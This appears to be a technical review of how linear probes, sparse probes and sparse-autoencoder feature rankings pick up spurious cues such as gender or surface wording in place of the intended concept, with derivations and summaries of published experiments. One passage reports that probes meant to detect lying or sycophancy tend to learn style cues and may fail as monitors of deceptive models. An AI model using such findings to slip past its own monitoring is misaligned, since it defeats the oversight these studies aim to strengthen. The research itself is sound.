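A positive score means "concept present", so the probe classifies this text correctly only if *a*_c is larger than *a*_s. The distances are squared because each one enters the score twice, through the probe's direction and through the text.

Take *a*_c = 1 and *a*_s = 2, with "professor" as the concept and "man" as the cue. Then *w* is (2, 4), and the four kinds of biography score as follows:

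| Biography | Activation (concept, cue) | Score | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professor | (1, 2) | 10 | Professor |
| Female nurse | (−1, −2) | −10 | Nurse |
| Female professor | (1, −2) | −6 | Nurse |
| Male nurse | (−1, 2) | 6 | Professor |

Profession contributes to every score, but gender outweighs it four to one, so worst-group accuracy is zero. Real activations also scatter, and with random variation of standard deviation 1 along both the gender and profession directions, the probe correctly classifies 98.7 percent of the male professors and female nurses and about 9 percent of the others.

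The directions don't have to be at right angles. If the concept moves the activation by *d*_c and the cue moves it by *d*_s, the score is 2(*d*_c + *d*_s) · (*d*_c − *d*_s). The mixed terms cancel, leaving only the squared lengths. Reversing the correlation, so that all the professors are women, doesn't change which feature the probe learns either.

Most probes in the literature use logistic regression instead. On the noise-free data above, gradient descent from zero gives the same direction, because each update adds a multiple of a training activation and all the training activations lie on one line. The two methods differ when the cue varies more than the concept. If the variation is independent and normally distributed, the best linear classifier divides each difference by its variance, and the sign of the score then depends on *a*_c²/σ_c² − *a*_s²/σ_s². With standard deviations of 1 for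 the concept and 4 for the cue, this is 1 − 4/16, which is positive, so the concept determines the sign. A logistic probe, unlike a difference-in-means probe, can therefore give more weight to a small, reliable difference than to a large, erratic one.

### Why some properties move the activations more

Part of the reason is pooling, since averaging over tokens favors whatever recurs through a text. The model's training matters too. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to detect two yes-or-no features in the same input, one a simple linear function of it and the other highly nonlinear. The network got both right on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the linear feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the nonlinear one about 5 percent. A feature that is equally often +*a* and −*a* has variance *a*², so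 these shares can be used directly in the formula above, and the probe would favor the linear feature by about ten to one.

Some of the gap comes from the order of learning, since it narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first. Features that are more common in the training data also account for more of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers. The network's outputs depended equally on both features, so when a probe learns one cue over another, that isn't evidence that the model relies on that cue more.

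A mean difference can pick up a cue even when the cue is not perfectly correlated with the concept. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for ten concepts by subtracting the average over all classes from each concept's average, using training sets in which about 90 percent of the examples came from one topic. The cosine similarity between these vectors and the topic's direction reached 0.849, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. At that similarity, the component along the topic's direction accounts for 72 percent of the vector's squared length (0.849² ≈ 0.72).

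### A tournament between 37 text features

A 2026 experiment tested the idea on 37 binary features of text, including language (Spanish or English), the presence of code, hedging, sycophancy, lying and the use of leetspeak, which swaps letters for digits. Any two features form a two-by-two grid. For language and code, the training set held Spanish code and English prose, one diagonal of the grid. The test set held the other diagonal, Spanish prose and English code, where the classifier's predictions show which feature it follows. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 gave usable grids, and training on each diagonal in turn produced 1,326 contests between features.

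Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same pool of topics for both classes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked their labels. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. One classifier was a linear probe on the model's activations, averaged over the passage. Another was the model itself, with its weights fine-tuned to output "X" or "Y" after each passage.

The margin of a contest is the classifier's log-odds in favor of feature A over feature B, averaged over the two held-out cells. If a classifier favors "Spanish" over "code" by 8 on Spanish prose and by 6 on English code, the margin is 7. The experiment's central proposal is that each feature has a single strength *s*, and that

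margin(A, B) ≈ *s*_A − *s*_B

This works like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts the result. To test it, the author estimated the strengths from every pair except one and predicted the result of the remaining one. The fit of these predictions, where 1 would be perfect, was 0.85 for probes and 0.74 for fine-tuning. The predicted winner was correct in 96.5 percent of pairs for probes and 92.4 percent for fine-tuning.

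A feature's probe strength roughly measured how far the feature moves the averaged activations, even for unusual features like leetspeak and text in capitals. This follows partly from the math, since a strongly regularized linear probe points roughly along the difference between the class averages, and the derivation above then shows which feature it favors. The experiment also shows that real activations are close enough to a sum of separate features for the derivation to apply. The features ranked almost the same in four other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99.

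Leetspeak and language were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to oneself as an AI were among the weakest, and for probes, all but harmfulness stayed near the bottom at every layer. This is a problem for monitoring models with probes. If the lies in a training set also differ from the true statements in tone, a probe will probably learn the tone, which may be one reason why deception probes often fail on new datasets. Making the lies more blatant hardly helps. Raising the intensity of the losing feature, for instance by making every sentence false, moved the probe's margin by only 0.22 on average, when the margin was often between 5 and 20, and it changed the winner in just one of 663 cases.

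Fine-tuning followed the activations less closely. The two strength rankings had a rank correlation of 0.63, and fine-tuned models picked up planted strings and other small marks that barely affect a passage's average activation. For some pairs of features, which one the model learned also depended on how their values were paired. The model learned mood when trained to separate confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones, but confidence when trained to separate confident, sad texts from hedged, happy ones. Probes almost never reversed in this way, as the derivation predicts. The author found no explanation for the reversals in fine-tuning.

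One possible remedy is to tell the model which feature matters. In one condition, the prompt asked it to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else. Naming the intended feature helped fine-tuning in most cases where fine-tuning had favored the other feature. With Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, this worked even for lying. The probes barely changed, although the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced how the model processed it. Apparently the instruction changes the model's answer but barely changes its activations on the passage, so *a*_c and *a*_s barely change either.

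The author reports that AI tools ran most of the experiments and that nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author worries most about the generated passages, which were only spot-checked. If the model that wrote the "lying" passages also changed their style in some consistent way, the measured strength of lying would include the effect of that style. The author gives the overall story about an 80 percent chance of being correct, and thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. The link between probes and activation differences seems the safest finding, because a derivation supports it. The exact position of lying or sycophancy in the ranking is much less certain.

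### How many exceptions does a probe need?

Suppose that a share *e* of the training texts break the correlation. The average activation of the concept class then lies at *a*_c along the concept direction but only at (1 − 2*e*)*a*_s along the cue direction. A difference-in-means probe gets the exceptions right if

*a*_c² > (1 − 2*e*)*a*_s²

With *a*_c = 1 and *a*_s = 2, *e* has to exceed 37.5 percent. One exception in a hundred examples reduces the cue's pull by 2 percent, as do a hundred exceptions in ten thousand.

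Logistic regression can do far better. If noise-free data includes even one female professor, at (1, −2), the gender rule misclassifies her, while the profession rule still classifies every example correctly. The boundary with the widest margin then depends on profession alone, and logistic regression approaches this boundary if trained long enough without a penalty on its weights.

Scatter makes exceptions less effective. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyzed linear networks trained on data that fall into clusters. In the simplest version, where the cluster averages are at right angles and have length one, the trained network gives the direction of a cluster that holds a share π of the data a weight of size

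π / (*V* + π)

where *V* is the average variance within clusters. Let one cluster hold 95 percent of the data and another 5 percent. If *V* is 0.01, their weights are 0.99 and 0.83, so the rare cluster counts almost as much as the common one. If *V* is 0.5, the weights are 0.66 and 0.09. Larger clusters also have a head start, because gradient descent learns their directions faster. In a small nonlinear network, Lim and colleagues saw the same tilt of the decision boundary towards the larger clusters, and it disappeared when they made the variance very small.

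In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of partial correlations in language models. They generated 382,459 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied how often two of these went together, such as positive sentiment and science. Probes on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B tracked the true labels about equally well at training-data correlations up to 0.5, and less well above that. For two equally common yes-or-no properties, a correlation of 0.5 means that 25 percent of the texts are exceptions, and a correlation of 0.9 means that 5 percent are. At correlations up to 0.9, the probes still identified the concepts better than any of the sparse autoencoders did. Mueller and colleagues note that, in theory, a couple of exceptions are enough to separate two concepts.

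When two text features competed, the number of exceptions mattered more than their share, for probes as well as for fine-tuning. That fits logistic regression better than a plain difference in means. Another experiment added a whole third cell of the grid to the training data, for example all the English code, with the label following the weaker feature. This moved nearly every margin towards the weaker feature by 10 to 20, and in 69 percent of cases the classifier also got the unseen fourth cell right. It failed consistently when the gap in strength was larger than about 12.7, and most of those failures involved lying and similar behaviors. A few exceptions may therefore do little to correct a lie detector, even if they are enough to correct a profession classifier.

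### A horse probe that has never seen a horse

A probe that follows a cue can still score well on ordinary test data. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tried to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from cues. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, so their results may not carry over to text.

They began with an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse", trained on 50 images with horses and 50 without. Next they ran it on more images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly labeled "horse". They then trained a second probe to tell these false positives from other images without horses. Although none of its training images contained a horse, they tested this second probe on detecting horses. Across 148 concepts, the second probes averaged 74 percent accuracy and the ordinary probes 81 percent, with chance at 50 percent. The average cosine similarity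 between the two probes for a concept was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the ordinary probes for two related concepts, sink and toilet.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the accuracy of ordinary probes comes from spurious correlations. Their comparison of a probe with a second one trained to recognize the first's false positives probably overstates this. False positives are by definition on the first probe's positive side, so the second probe is bound to point in a similar direction. Also, a false positive for "horse" may be a cow, which resembles a horse in its legs and coat and not only in its background.

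Their other test avoids this problem. They replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, so that a pasture no longer helped to find a horse. The accuracy of the ordinary probes fell from 82.9 to 55.1 percent. Some of the fall may be because pasted images look unnatural. But the accuracy of probes trained to respond only where the object appears fell only from 63.3 to 59.0 percent, so the objects must still have been recognizable to some extent.

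Difference-in-means probes scored 80.4 percent on normal images and 53.5 percent on random backgrounds. They did well with few training images but did not improve with more, whereas logistic probes kept improving. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to averaging, because one positive image without a cue hardly changes the average if the other 99 have it.

### Sparse probes choose one of a group

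So far every probe has spread its weight over both directions. Researchers who want to know which parts of a model carry a concept often prefer a sparse probe, which uses only a few inputs, such as single neurons or SAE features. They usually train one by adding an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values. SAE training applies the same penalty to feature strengths. In linear regression, this method is called the lasso.

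Zou and Hastie (2005) wrote in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* that the lasso, which uses an L1 penalty, tends to select one variable from a correlated group "and does not care which one is selected". If two inputs are identical, for example, only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. If that sum should be 1, the L1 penalty is the same for the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), so it doesn't favor any of them. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, is 1 for (1, 0) but 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), and it is always smallest for an even split.

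In the ambiguous set, a feature for nursing words and a feature for female pronouns are nearly identical inputs because they are active in the same biographies. If the inputs are put on the same scale, as Zou and Hastie do, an L1 probe may keep either one, depending on chance variation in the sample. Without that scaling, L1 favors the larger input. In the example with *a*_c = 1 and *a*_s = 2, the cue produces a given score with half the weight that the concept needs, so the solution with the smallest L1 penalty uses only the cue.

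Repeating the selection on many random subsamples can understate the importance of correlated features, as Faletto and Bien (2022) show in *Cluster Stability Selection*. They proved, for a simple case with two equally good proxies for a hidden variable, that the lasso tends to select either one with equal probability and doesn't add the other until much later. With *q* such proxies, each is selected in only about 1/*q* of the subsamples. In a simulation with ten of them, many ranked below variables that were individually worse predictors. Faletto and Bien therefore count how often any member of a correlated group is selected. This makes the group less likely to be overlooked, but it doesn't distinguish the concept from the cue if both belong to the same group.

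Language models show the same instability. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, trained L1 probes on Gemma 3 4B to separate questions the model answered correctly ten times out of ten from questions it always got wrong. From 348,160 neurons, the probes selected between 4 and 10, depending on the question set. Of the 22 neurons selected across three sets, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron.

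Cavus and colleagues then refitted the probes on resampled data. The overlap between two selections, defined as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either, averaged 0.45 to 0.69. For two selections of ten neurons, an overlap of 0.45 means that they share about six. They also ranked the neurons with an L2 penalty. At most a quarter of the neurons selected with L1 were among the top neurons in that ranking, and for one question set none were.

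The probes still detected wrong answers well. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the area under the ROC curve was 0.974. This is the chance that the probe scores a random wrong answer above a random right one, so guessing would give 0.5. A probe trained on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, reached 0.868 on BioASQ, although the probes trained separately on the two sets shared only four neurons. Switching off the neurons selected for TriviaQA lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, but switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2 percent. Good detection is therefore weak evidence that the selected neurons are the ones that carry the concept, because other neurons correlated with them could often have taken their place.

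## How are sparse features selected by firing frequency, and when does that fail?

Scoring each sparse feature on its own is simpler than training an L1 probe. A researcher runs an SAE on labeled texts, measures how differently each feature behaves in the two classes, and keeps the features with the largest differences. This takes little computation even for a dictionary of 65,536 features, and selecting one feature no longer excludes others correlated with it. But a feature that detects a cue can score higher than one that detects the concept, even when many of the texts contain one without the other.

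### Five scores

A researcher pools a feature's strengths across each text's tokens into one value. The feature fires on a text if this value exceeds a threshold, and its firing frequency is the share of texts on which it fires. In the table, *q*₁ and *q*₀ are a feature's firing frequencies in the two classes, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are its average values.

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Frequency difference | *q*₁ − *q*₀ |
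| Smoothed frequency ratio | (*q*₁ + ε) / (*q*₀ + ε), where the small constant ε prevents division by zero |
| Mean activation difference | *m*₁ − *m*₀ |
| Cohen's *d* | (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *s*, where *s* is the pooled standard deviation within the classes |
| ROC-AUC | Chance that a random text from class 1 has a higher value than a random text from class 0 |

The frequency difference and the frequency ratio ignore how strongly a feature fires. The mean activation difference depends heavily on it, so a feature with large values can outrank a more reliable one with small values. Cohen's *d* removes this effect by dividing by the spread, and ROC-AUC removes it by using only the order of the values. If features take only the values 0 and 1, the mean difference equals the frequency difference and ROC-AUC (with ties counted as half) equals (1 + *q*₁ − *q*₀)/2, so these three scores rank features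 identically.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used three of the scores to look for features that respond to reasoning. They sampled 1,000 texts each from collections of worked-out answers and from general web text, cut them into 64-token pieces, and took each feature's maximum activation over the tokens. They kept the 100 features with the highest Cohen's *d*. The average *d* of these features ranged from 0.60 to 1.04 across models, layers and datasets.

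For one model and layer, Ma and colleagues repeated the selection with ROC-AUC and with the smoothed frequency ratio, setting ε to 0.01. All three lists overlapped substantially. The two new lists had the same average *d* (0.830) and the same average ROC-AUC (0.667), so they probably contained nearly the same features. One reason may be that a feature had to reach a minimum *d* and a minimum ROC-AUC to enter either list. Agreement between the scores doesn't show that the features detect reasoning. A feature for the word "wait", which is common in written-out reasoning, would score well on all three measures. Ma and colleagues also found that inserting a few words into ordinary text activated many of the selected features.

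In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied a threshold instead of ranking features. For tasks such as detecting toxic comments and harmful prompts, they summed each feature's activations over all tokens and recorded a 1 if the sum exceeded 1 and a 0 otherwise. They then gave all of these values to a logistic regression. They describe the threshold as an implicit form of feature selection because it discards weak activations.

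On toxicity detection in several languages, Gallifant and colleagues compared this method with keeping only the 10, 20 or 50 features with the largest mean activation differences. When they varied the amount of training data, the full set of on/off values reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.85 to 0.90, and the selected features reached 0.75 to 0.80. But averaged over transfers between languages, the selected features had the higher mean and the lower variance. Neither comparison shows which method is better at avoiding cues, because the experiments did not separate a cue from the concept.

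How strengths are combined across a text can also create a cue. If an irrelevant feature fires by accident on one token in a thousand, the chance that it fires somewhere in a text of *n* tokens is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 6 percent for 64 tokens and 47 percent for 640. If one class has much longer texts, many irrelevant features will therefore fire in a much larger share of that class's texts. Cutting all texts to the same length, as Ma and colleagues did, prevents this, but adding up strengths over a whole text does not.

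### Discarding features that fire often

Some researchers treat a high firing frequency as a reason to discard a feature. In *Model Directions, Not Words*, Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) used sparse features instead of words to build topic models, which sort documents into themes. Before training, they removed every feature that was active in more than 1 percent of the SAE's training data or appeared in more than 90 percent of the documents. They liken the second rule to the usual practice of deleting very common words. They also removed features whose descriptions mentioned programming, math, grammar, formatting or stop words.

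Zheng and colleagues call this filtering crucial and report that their models did poorly without it. This is good evidence that filtering helps topic models, where a feature that fires in nearly every document can't be used to distinguish one theme from another. It is weaker evidence for the frequency ceiling itself, because their claim is about all the filters together.

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) adapted the same filters to labeled data in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. One of their datasets contains public comments from California city council meetings, labeled as civil or uncivil. They kept the 1 percent ceiling but lowered the limit on documents from 90 to 70 percent. They then rescaled each remaining feature to a standard deviation of one, kept between 16 and 256 features with the largest absolute mean differences, and trained L1 probes on them.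 Because such probes are unstable, they ranked features by their median position across several fits. Finally, they read the descriptions and picked features by hand.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) takes the opposite approach to frequent features, proposing to keep the features with the highest average absolute activation. This average equals the fraction of texts on which a feature fires multiplied by its average strength when it fires. A feature that fires on half of all texts with strength 1 scores 0.5, while one that fires on 1 percent of texts with strength 10 scores 0.1.

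A statistical test then compares each remaining feature with its knockoff, an artificial variable that has the same relations to the other features but no link of its own to the label. The test selects features that predict the label clearly better than their knockoffs, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. This protects against features that seem useful by chance, but the test can still select cues because they do predict the label in the data at hand.

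### When the cue ranks first

A short calculation with invented rates illustrates when ranking features by frequency difference places the cue's feature above the concept's. It assumes that the concept determines the class, one feature responds only to the concept, and another responds only to the cue.

The concept feature fires on a share *t* of the texts with the concept (its hit rate) and on a share *f* of the texts without it (its false-alarm rate). Its frequency difference, or gap, is

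*t* − *f*

The cue feature fires on a share *u* of the texts with the cue and on a share *v* of those without it. The cue is present in a share *p*₁ of the texts with the concept and a share *p*₀ of the others. The cue feature therefore fires on a share *u p*₁ + *v*(1 − *p*₁) of the first class and *u p*₀ + *v*(1 − *p*₀) of the second. Subtracting gives its gap:

(*u* − *v*)(*p*₁ − *p*₀)

The cue ranks first when this is larger than *t* − *f*, or equivalently when

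*p*₁ − *p*₀ > (*t* − *f*) / (*u* − *v*)

For example, a concept feature with *t* = 0.75 and *f* = 0.05 has a gap of 0.70, and a cue feature with *u* = 0.98 and *v* = 0.01 has a gap of 0.97(*p*₁ − *p*₀), so the cue feature ranks higher once *p*₁ − *p*₀ exceeds about 0.72. If exceptions are equally common in both classes, this happens whenever fewer than about 14 percent of the texts break the correlation. As with a difference-in-means probe, only the share of exceptions matters, so collecting more texts with the same share of exceptions doesn't help.

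The other scores have different thresholds for when the cue feature outranks the concept feature. Suppose the cue is present in 90 percent of one class and 10 percent of the other. The cue feature then fires on 88.3 percent and 10.7 percent of the texts in the two classes, a gap of 0.776, which is larger than the concept feature's gap. Its Cohen's *d*, computed from the on/off values, is also higher, at 2.46 versus 2.04. But the smoothed ratio, with ε at 0.01, is 12.7 for the concept feature and 7.6 for the cue feature, because the ratio falls sharply when a feature fires in the wrong class.

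This doesn't make the ratio safer in general, because it is vulnerable to rare cues that occur in only one class, whereas the frequency difference is vulnerable to common cues. The abbreviation "RN", for example, might be present for 40 percent of nurses and no professors. Its gap would be only 0.39, far below the concept's 0.70, but its smoothed ratio would be 20.4, well above the concept's 12.7.

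### Comparing texts that share the cue

A researcher who knows the cue can correct for it by splitting the texts by whether they contain it, computing the frequency difference within each group, and averaging the results. The table shows this calculation for 1,000 invented nurses and 1,000 invented professors, using the rates from the example and being a woman as the cue.

| Texts | Cue feature fires on | Concept feature fires on |
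|---|---|---|
| All: 1,000 nurses, 1,000 professors | 883 nurses, 107 professors | 750 nurses, 50 professors |
| Women: 900 nurses, 100 professors | 882 nurses, 98 professors | 675 nurses, 5 professors |
| Men: 100 nurses, 900 professors | 1 nurse, 9 professors | 75 nurses, 45 professors |

Among women, the cue feature fires on 98 percent of both nurses and professors, and among men it fires on 1 percent of both, so its gap is zero in each group. The concept feature fires on 75 percent of nurses and 5 percent of professors in both groups, so its gap stays at 0.70. Comparing professions within each gender therefore selects the concept feature in cases where it would otherwise rank below the cue feature because a word is easier to detect than a concept.

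Such differences in reliability occur in real SAEs. In *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), one SAE for Gemma-2-2B had a feature for variants of the word "short", but its best feature for starting with the letter S had an F1 score of only 0.81. No SAE for this model had a set of first-letter features that matched linear probes trained on the same activations. SAEs with few active features per token tended to have low hit rates, and those with many tended to have more false alarms, both of which reduce *t* − *f*.

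The repair works only for cues that the researcher has identified and can detect in each text. If female nurses also tend to have shorter biographies than female professors, a feature that responds to length keeps its gap. The cue feature may also keep a gap if the cue is stronger in one class. For example, if biographies of female nurses use "she" more often than biographies of female professors, a feature that fails to fire on some uses of the word will fire on more of the nurses' biographies.

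### When concept and cue always coincide

In the ambiguous set, *p*₁ − *p*₀ is 1, so the cue feature ranks higher whenever *u* − *v* is larger than *t* − *f*. In the example, these differences are 0.97 and 0.70. Comparing within groups does not help, because each group contains only one profession.

A few exceptions can be enough to make the comparison possible. An irrelevant feature that fires at random on 70 percent of all texts would match the concept feature's gap among women if it fired on none of the female professors' texts. With ten female professors, the chance of this is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, so it is unlikely to happen even once in a dictionary of 16,384 features. With three, the chance is 2.7 percent, and several such features could rank as high as the concept feature.

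### When the concept is split over several features

An SAE can split one concept across several features, which is called feature splitting. For example, a larger or sparser dictionary may divide "mathematics" into separate features for algebra and geometry. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". They detected such splits by training probes on a growing number of features. They counted a feature as part of the same concept if adding it raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03.

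Splitting lowers the frequency difference because each feature fires on only some of the cases. Suppose the concept feature from the example splits into three, each with a third of the hits and a third of the false alarms. Each then has a frequency difference of 0.23, so the cue ranks first once *p*₁ − *p*₀ exceeds 0.24. This can happen even if 37 percent of the texts break the correlation. The three features together still detect the concept as well as before, but a ranking of single features doesn't show this.

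Comparing within groups fixes only part of the problem. It lowers the cue's gap to zero, so all three parts rank above it. But a researcher who keeps only the top feature would still miss about three quarters of the texts with the concept. Training a probe on several of the top features, as Chanin and colleagues did, can recover more of those texts.

A dictionary can also split a concept along the spurious cue. If it had one feature for male nurses and another for female nurses, the first would never fire on the ambiguous set, so no score would select it. A classifier built on the feature for female nurses would then miss male nurses, even though that feature does detect nursing. If some male nurses are available, comparing within groups shows that the selected feature works only for women and that another is needed for men.

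### When a narrower feature absorbs the concept

A feature that seems to track a concept sometimes fails to fire on particular cases for no apparent reason. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. In one clear case they found, the feature for words that start with S fired on most such words but not on "short". The feature for the word "short" fired instead, and its direction contained a component of the "starts with S" direction.

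To check whether this component mattered, Chanin and colleagues gave the model examples of words with their first letters and had it name the first letter of "short". Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the correct letter. The effect was no longer significant when they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction before ablating the feature. The information about the first letter had therefore moved into the narrower feature.

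This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Every occurrence of "short" also starts with S, so an SAE with separate features for "short" and for starting with S has to activate both. If the two directions are at right angles and each feature activates with a strength of 1, the L1 penalty is 2. A single feature that points along their sum reconstructs the same activation with a strength of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41, and the general starts-with-S feature doesn't have to activate.

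Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with a small artificial dataset of four known features. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered each of them. In another test, one feature was present in 5 percent of the inputs and occurred only with a second feature, which was present in 25 percent. The SAE's feature for the more common one stopped firing whenever both were present, so it missed a fifth of its cases.

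They also found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, and it was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features per token. Their measure probably understates the problem, because it counts only cases in which a single narrower feature takes over completely. However, the experiments on language models covered only the first letters of words, and a concept that recurs throughout a text may be less affected. If a general nursing feature doesn't fire on "midwife", it can still fire on "patient" or "ward" elsewhere in the biography.

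Absorption lowers the hit rate *t*, which makes it easier for a cue to rank first. Comparing within groups removes the cue's advantage, but the feature still misses the same cases. This comparison helps least when the cue is the absorbing word. For example, "RN" almost always implies nursing, so an SAE might learn an "RN" feature that includes the nursing direction and a general nursing feature that does not fire on "RN". In very short texts where "RN" is the only sign of nursing, the general feature would have a hit rate near zero. Its gap would reappear only if the data include nurses whose biographies don't use the abbreviation, and only among those nurses.

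### When the concept is rare

The calculation so far assumed that every example in one class contains the concept, but labels are often broader than the concept. A researcher might want a feature that detects threats but have only comments labeled as toxic or not toxic. If 5 percent of the toxic comments and none of the non-toxic ones contain a threat, the threat feature's gap shrinks from 0.70 to 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035. A cue feature with the rates from the example is then selected instead if the cue is just four percentage points more common in toxic comments.

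Comparing texts within groups that share the cue fixes this in principle, because the cue's gap falls to zero while the threat feature's gap stays at 0.035. In practice, a gap this small is hard to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 texts per class in a group, an irrelevant feature that fires on half of all texts has about a 6 percent chance of showing a gap at least as large. With 10,000 texts per class, the chance is less than one in a million.

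A preliminary filter can also discard a rare concept's feature before the two classes are compared, and the later comparison can't recover it. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* proposes ranking features by average absolute activation. This puts rarely active features at a disadvantage unless they activate very strongly when they fire.

### When a frequency ceiling removes the concept

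A frequency ceiling can remove a common concept while keeping a rare cue. Suppose a feature for polite wording is active on 2 percent of the SAE's training data, and a feature for leaf blowers on 0.01 percent. A 1 percent ceiling removes the first and keeps the second. If the council comments about leaf blowers happen to be unusually angry, the leaf blower feature may then be among the best remaining predictors of incivility.

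The limits on documents are less likely to cause this. With *t* = 0.75 and *f* = 0.05, if a share *c* of the texts in a collection have the concept, a concept feature fires on a share 0.05 + 0.70*c* of the collection. It exceeds the 70 percent limit of Feldman and colleagues only if more than about 93 percent of the texts have the concept, and it can never exceed the 90 percent limit of Zheng and colleagues. The 1 percent ceiling is riskier because it excludes features based on how common they are in the SAE's training data, regardless of how well they separate the two classes.

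Comparing within groups can't recover a concept feature that the frequency filter has already deleted. A researcher can avoid this problem by scoring all the features before filtering, then inspecting the frequent ones that rank highly. Filtering by description carries a similar risk. Deleting every feature described as grammatical may help a profession classifier by removing gender pronouns, but it may also remove features that a classifier of writing style needs.

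### Why sparsity preserves a stable cue

All of these cases assume that the SAE has learned at least one feature for the concept. Ma and colleagues prove a theorem about a simple model in which sparsity suppresses most of a varied concept while a stable cue survives. They had reasoning in mind, which can take many forms but often comes with the same few words. In their model, the activation on a piece of reasoning is

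*h* = *a v*₁ + *b g*

The direction *v*₁ represents the cue, such as the word "wait", and *a* is the cue's strength. The vector *g* represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It is random and spread evenly over *k* − 1 other directions. Its average squared length is 1, so the varied part *b g* has an average squared length, or energy, of *b*².

Ma and colleagues give the SAE a perfect dictionary that contains all *k* directions at right angles to each other. The strengths *z* then minimize

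‖*h* − *Wz*‖₂² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the columns of *W* are the directions and λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. Because the directions are at right angles, each strength has its own simple solution. The penalty shrinks every coordinate of *h* by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that.

The cue is a single coordinate of size *a*, so it keeps a strength of *a* − λ/2 as long as *a* is larger than λ/2. The varied part has *k* − 1 coordinates, each with a typical size of *b*/√(*k* − 1). The more directions it is spread over, the smaller each coordinate becomes, and the fewer exceed λ/2. The theorem bounds the average energy that remains in these coordinates:

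E‖*z*₂:ₖ‖² ≤ *b*² √(2/π) · exp(−*u*²/2) / *u*, where *u* = λ√(*k* − 1) / (2*b*)

Here *u* is the cutoff λ/2 divided by the typical size of a coordinate, and is unrelated to the hit rate *u* of the cue feature. When λ/*b* = 0.2 and there are 100 directions, *u* is 1 and the bound allows about 48 percent of the varied part's energy to remain. With 900 directions, *u* is 3 and the bound is about 0.3 percent. A cue with *a* = *b* starts with the same energy as the varied part but keeps 81 percent of that energy in both cases, because its strength falls only from *b* to 0.9*b*.

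An exact formula in the proof gives about 15 percent for 100 directions and 0.04 percent for 900, so the suppression in this model is even stronger than the theorem's bound implies.

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the *K* largest strengths. On average, the varied part keeps at most a share

*K*(2 log(2(*k* − 1)) + 2) / (*k* − 1)

of its energy. With *K* = 10 and 900 directions, that is about 19 percent. With 100 directions, the formula gives more than 100 percent and so sets no limit. The cue survives whenever it is larger than the *K*-th largest coordinate of the varied part.

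This effect differs from absorption, which requires one property to imply another and changes the features that the SAE learns. In the theorem, the dictionary is perfect, and the loss comes only from spreading the concept over many directions. If a concept loses most of its energy this way, comparing frequencies within cue groups doesn't help much, because it lowers the cue's score but no strong concept feature is left to replace it. A linear probe on the original activations might still detect the concept, because the sparsity penalty hasn't affected them.

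The model makes strong assumptions. Real dictionaries contain many more directions than the activation has dimensions, so the directions overlap. The theorem also describes the best strengths for a fixed dictionary, whereas a real SAE learns its dictionary and computes strengths with a simple encoder. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs behave.

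The most important assumption is that the varied part averages to zero and has no preferred direction, so different pieces of reasoning share only the cue. If they shared another component, it would be a stable direction like *v*₁, and by the same argument it should survive. An evenly spread random vector is also close to the worst case for a sparse code. If reasoning instead came in a few dozen recurring types, an SAE could learn a feature for each, and the problem would be that the concept is split across those features. The theorem therefore applies to concepts with no common core, but it doesn't establish whether reasoning or any other concept is like that.

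Experiments with a different kind of SAE suggest that the usual design does favor surface features, though they don't test the theorem directly. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open language model. Some SAEs reconstructed each token's activation, as usual, while others reconstructed the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. The researchers sampled 1,000 features from each SAE and checked whether the passages that activated each feature most strongly shared a meaning that no simple surface pattern, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. They found such a shared meaning for 17.2 percent of the features in a standard token-level SAE and 34.8 percent in the SAE trained on averages.

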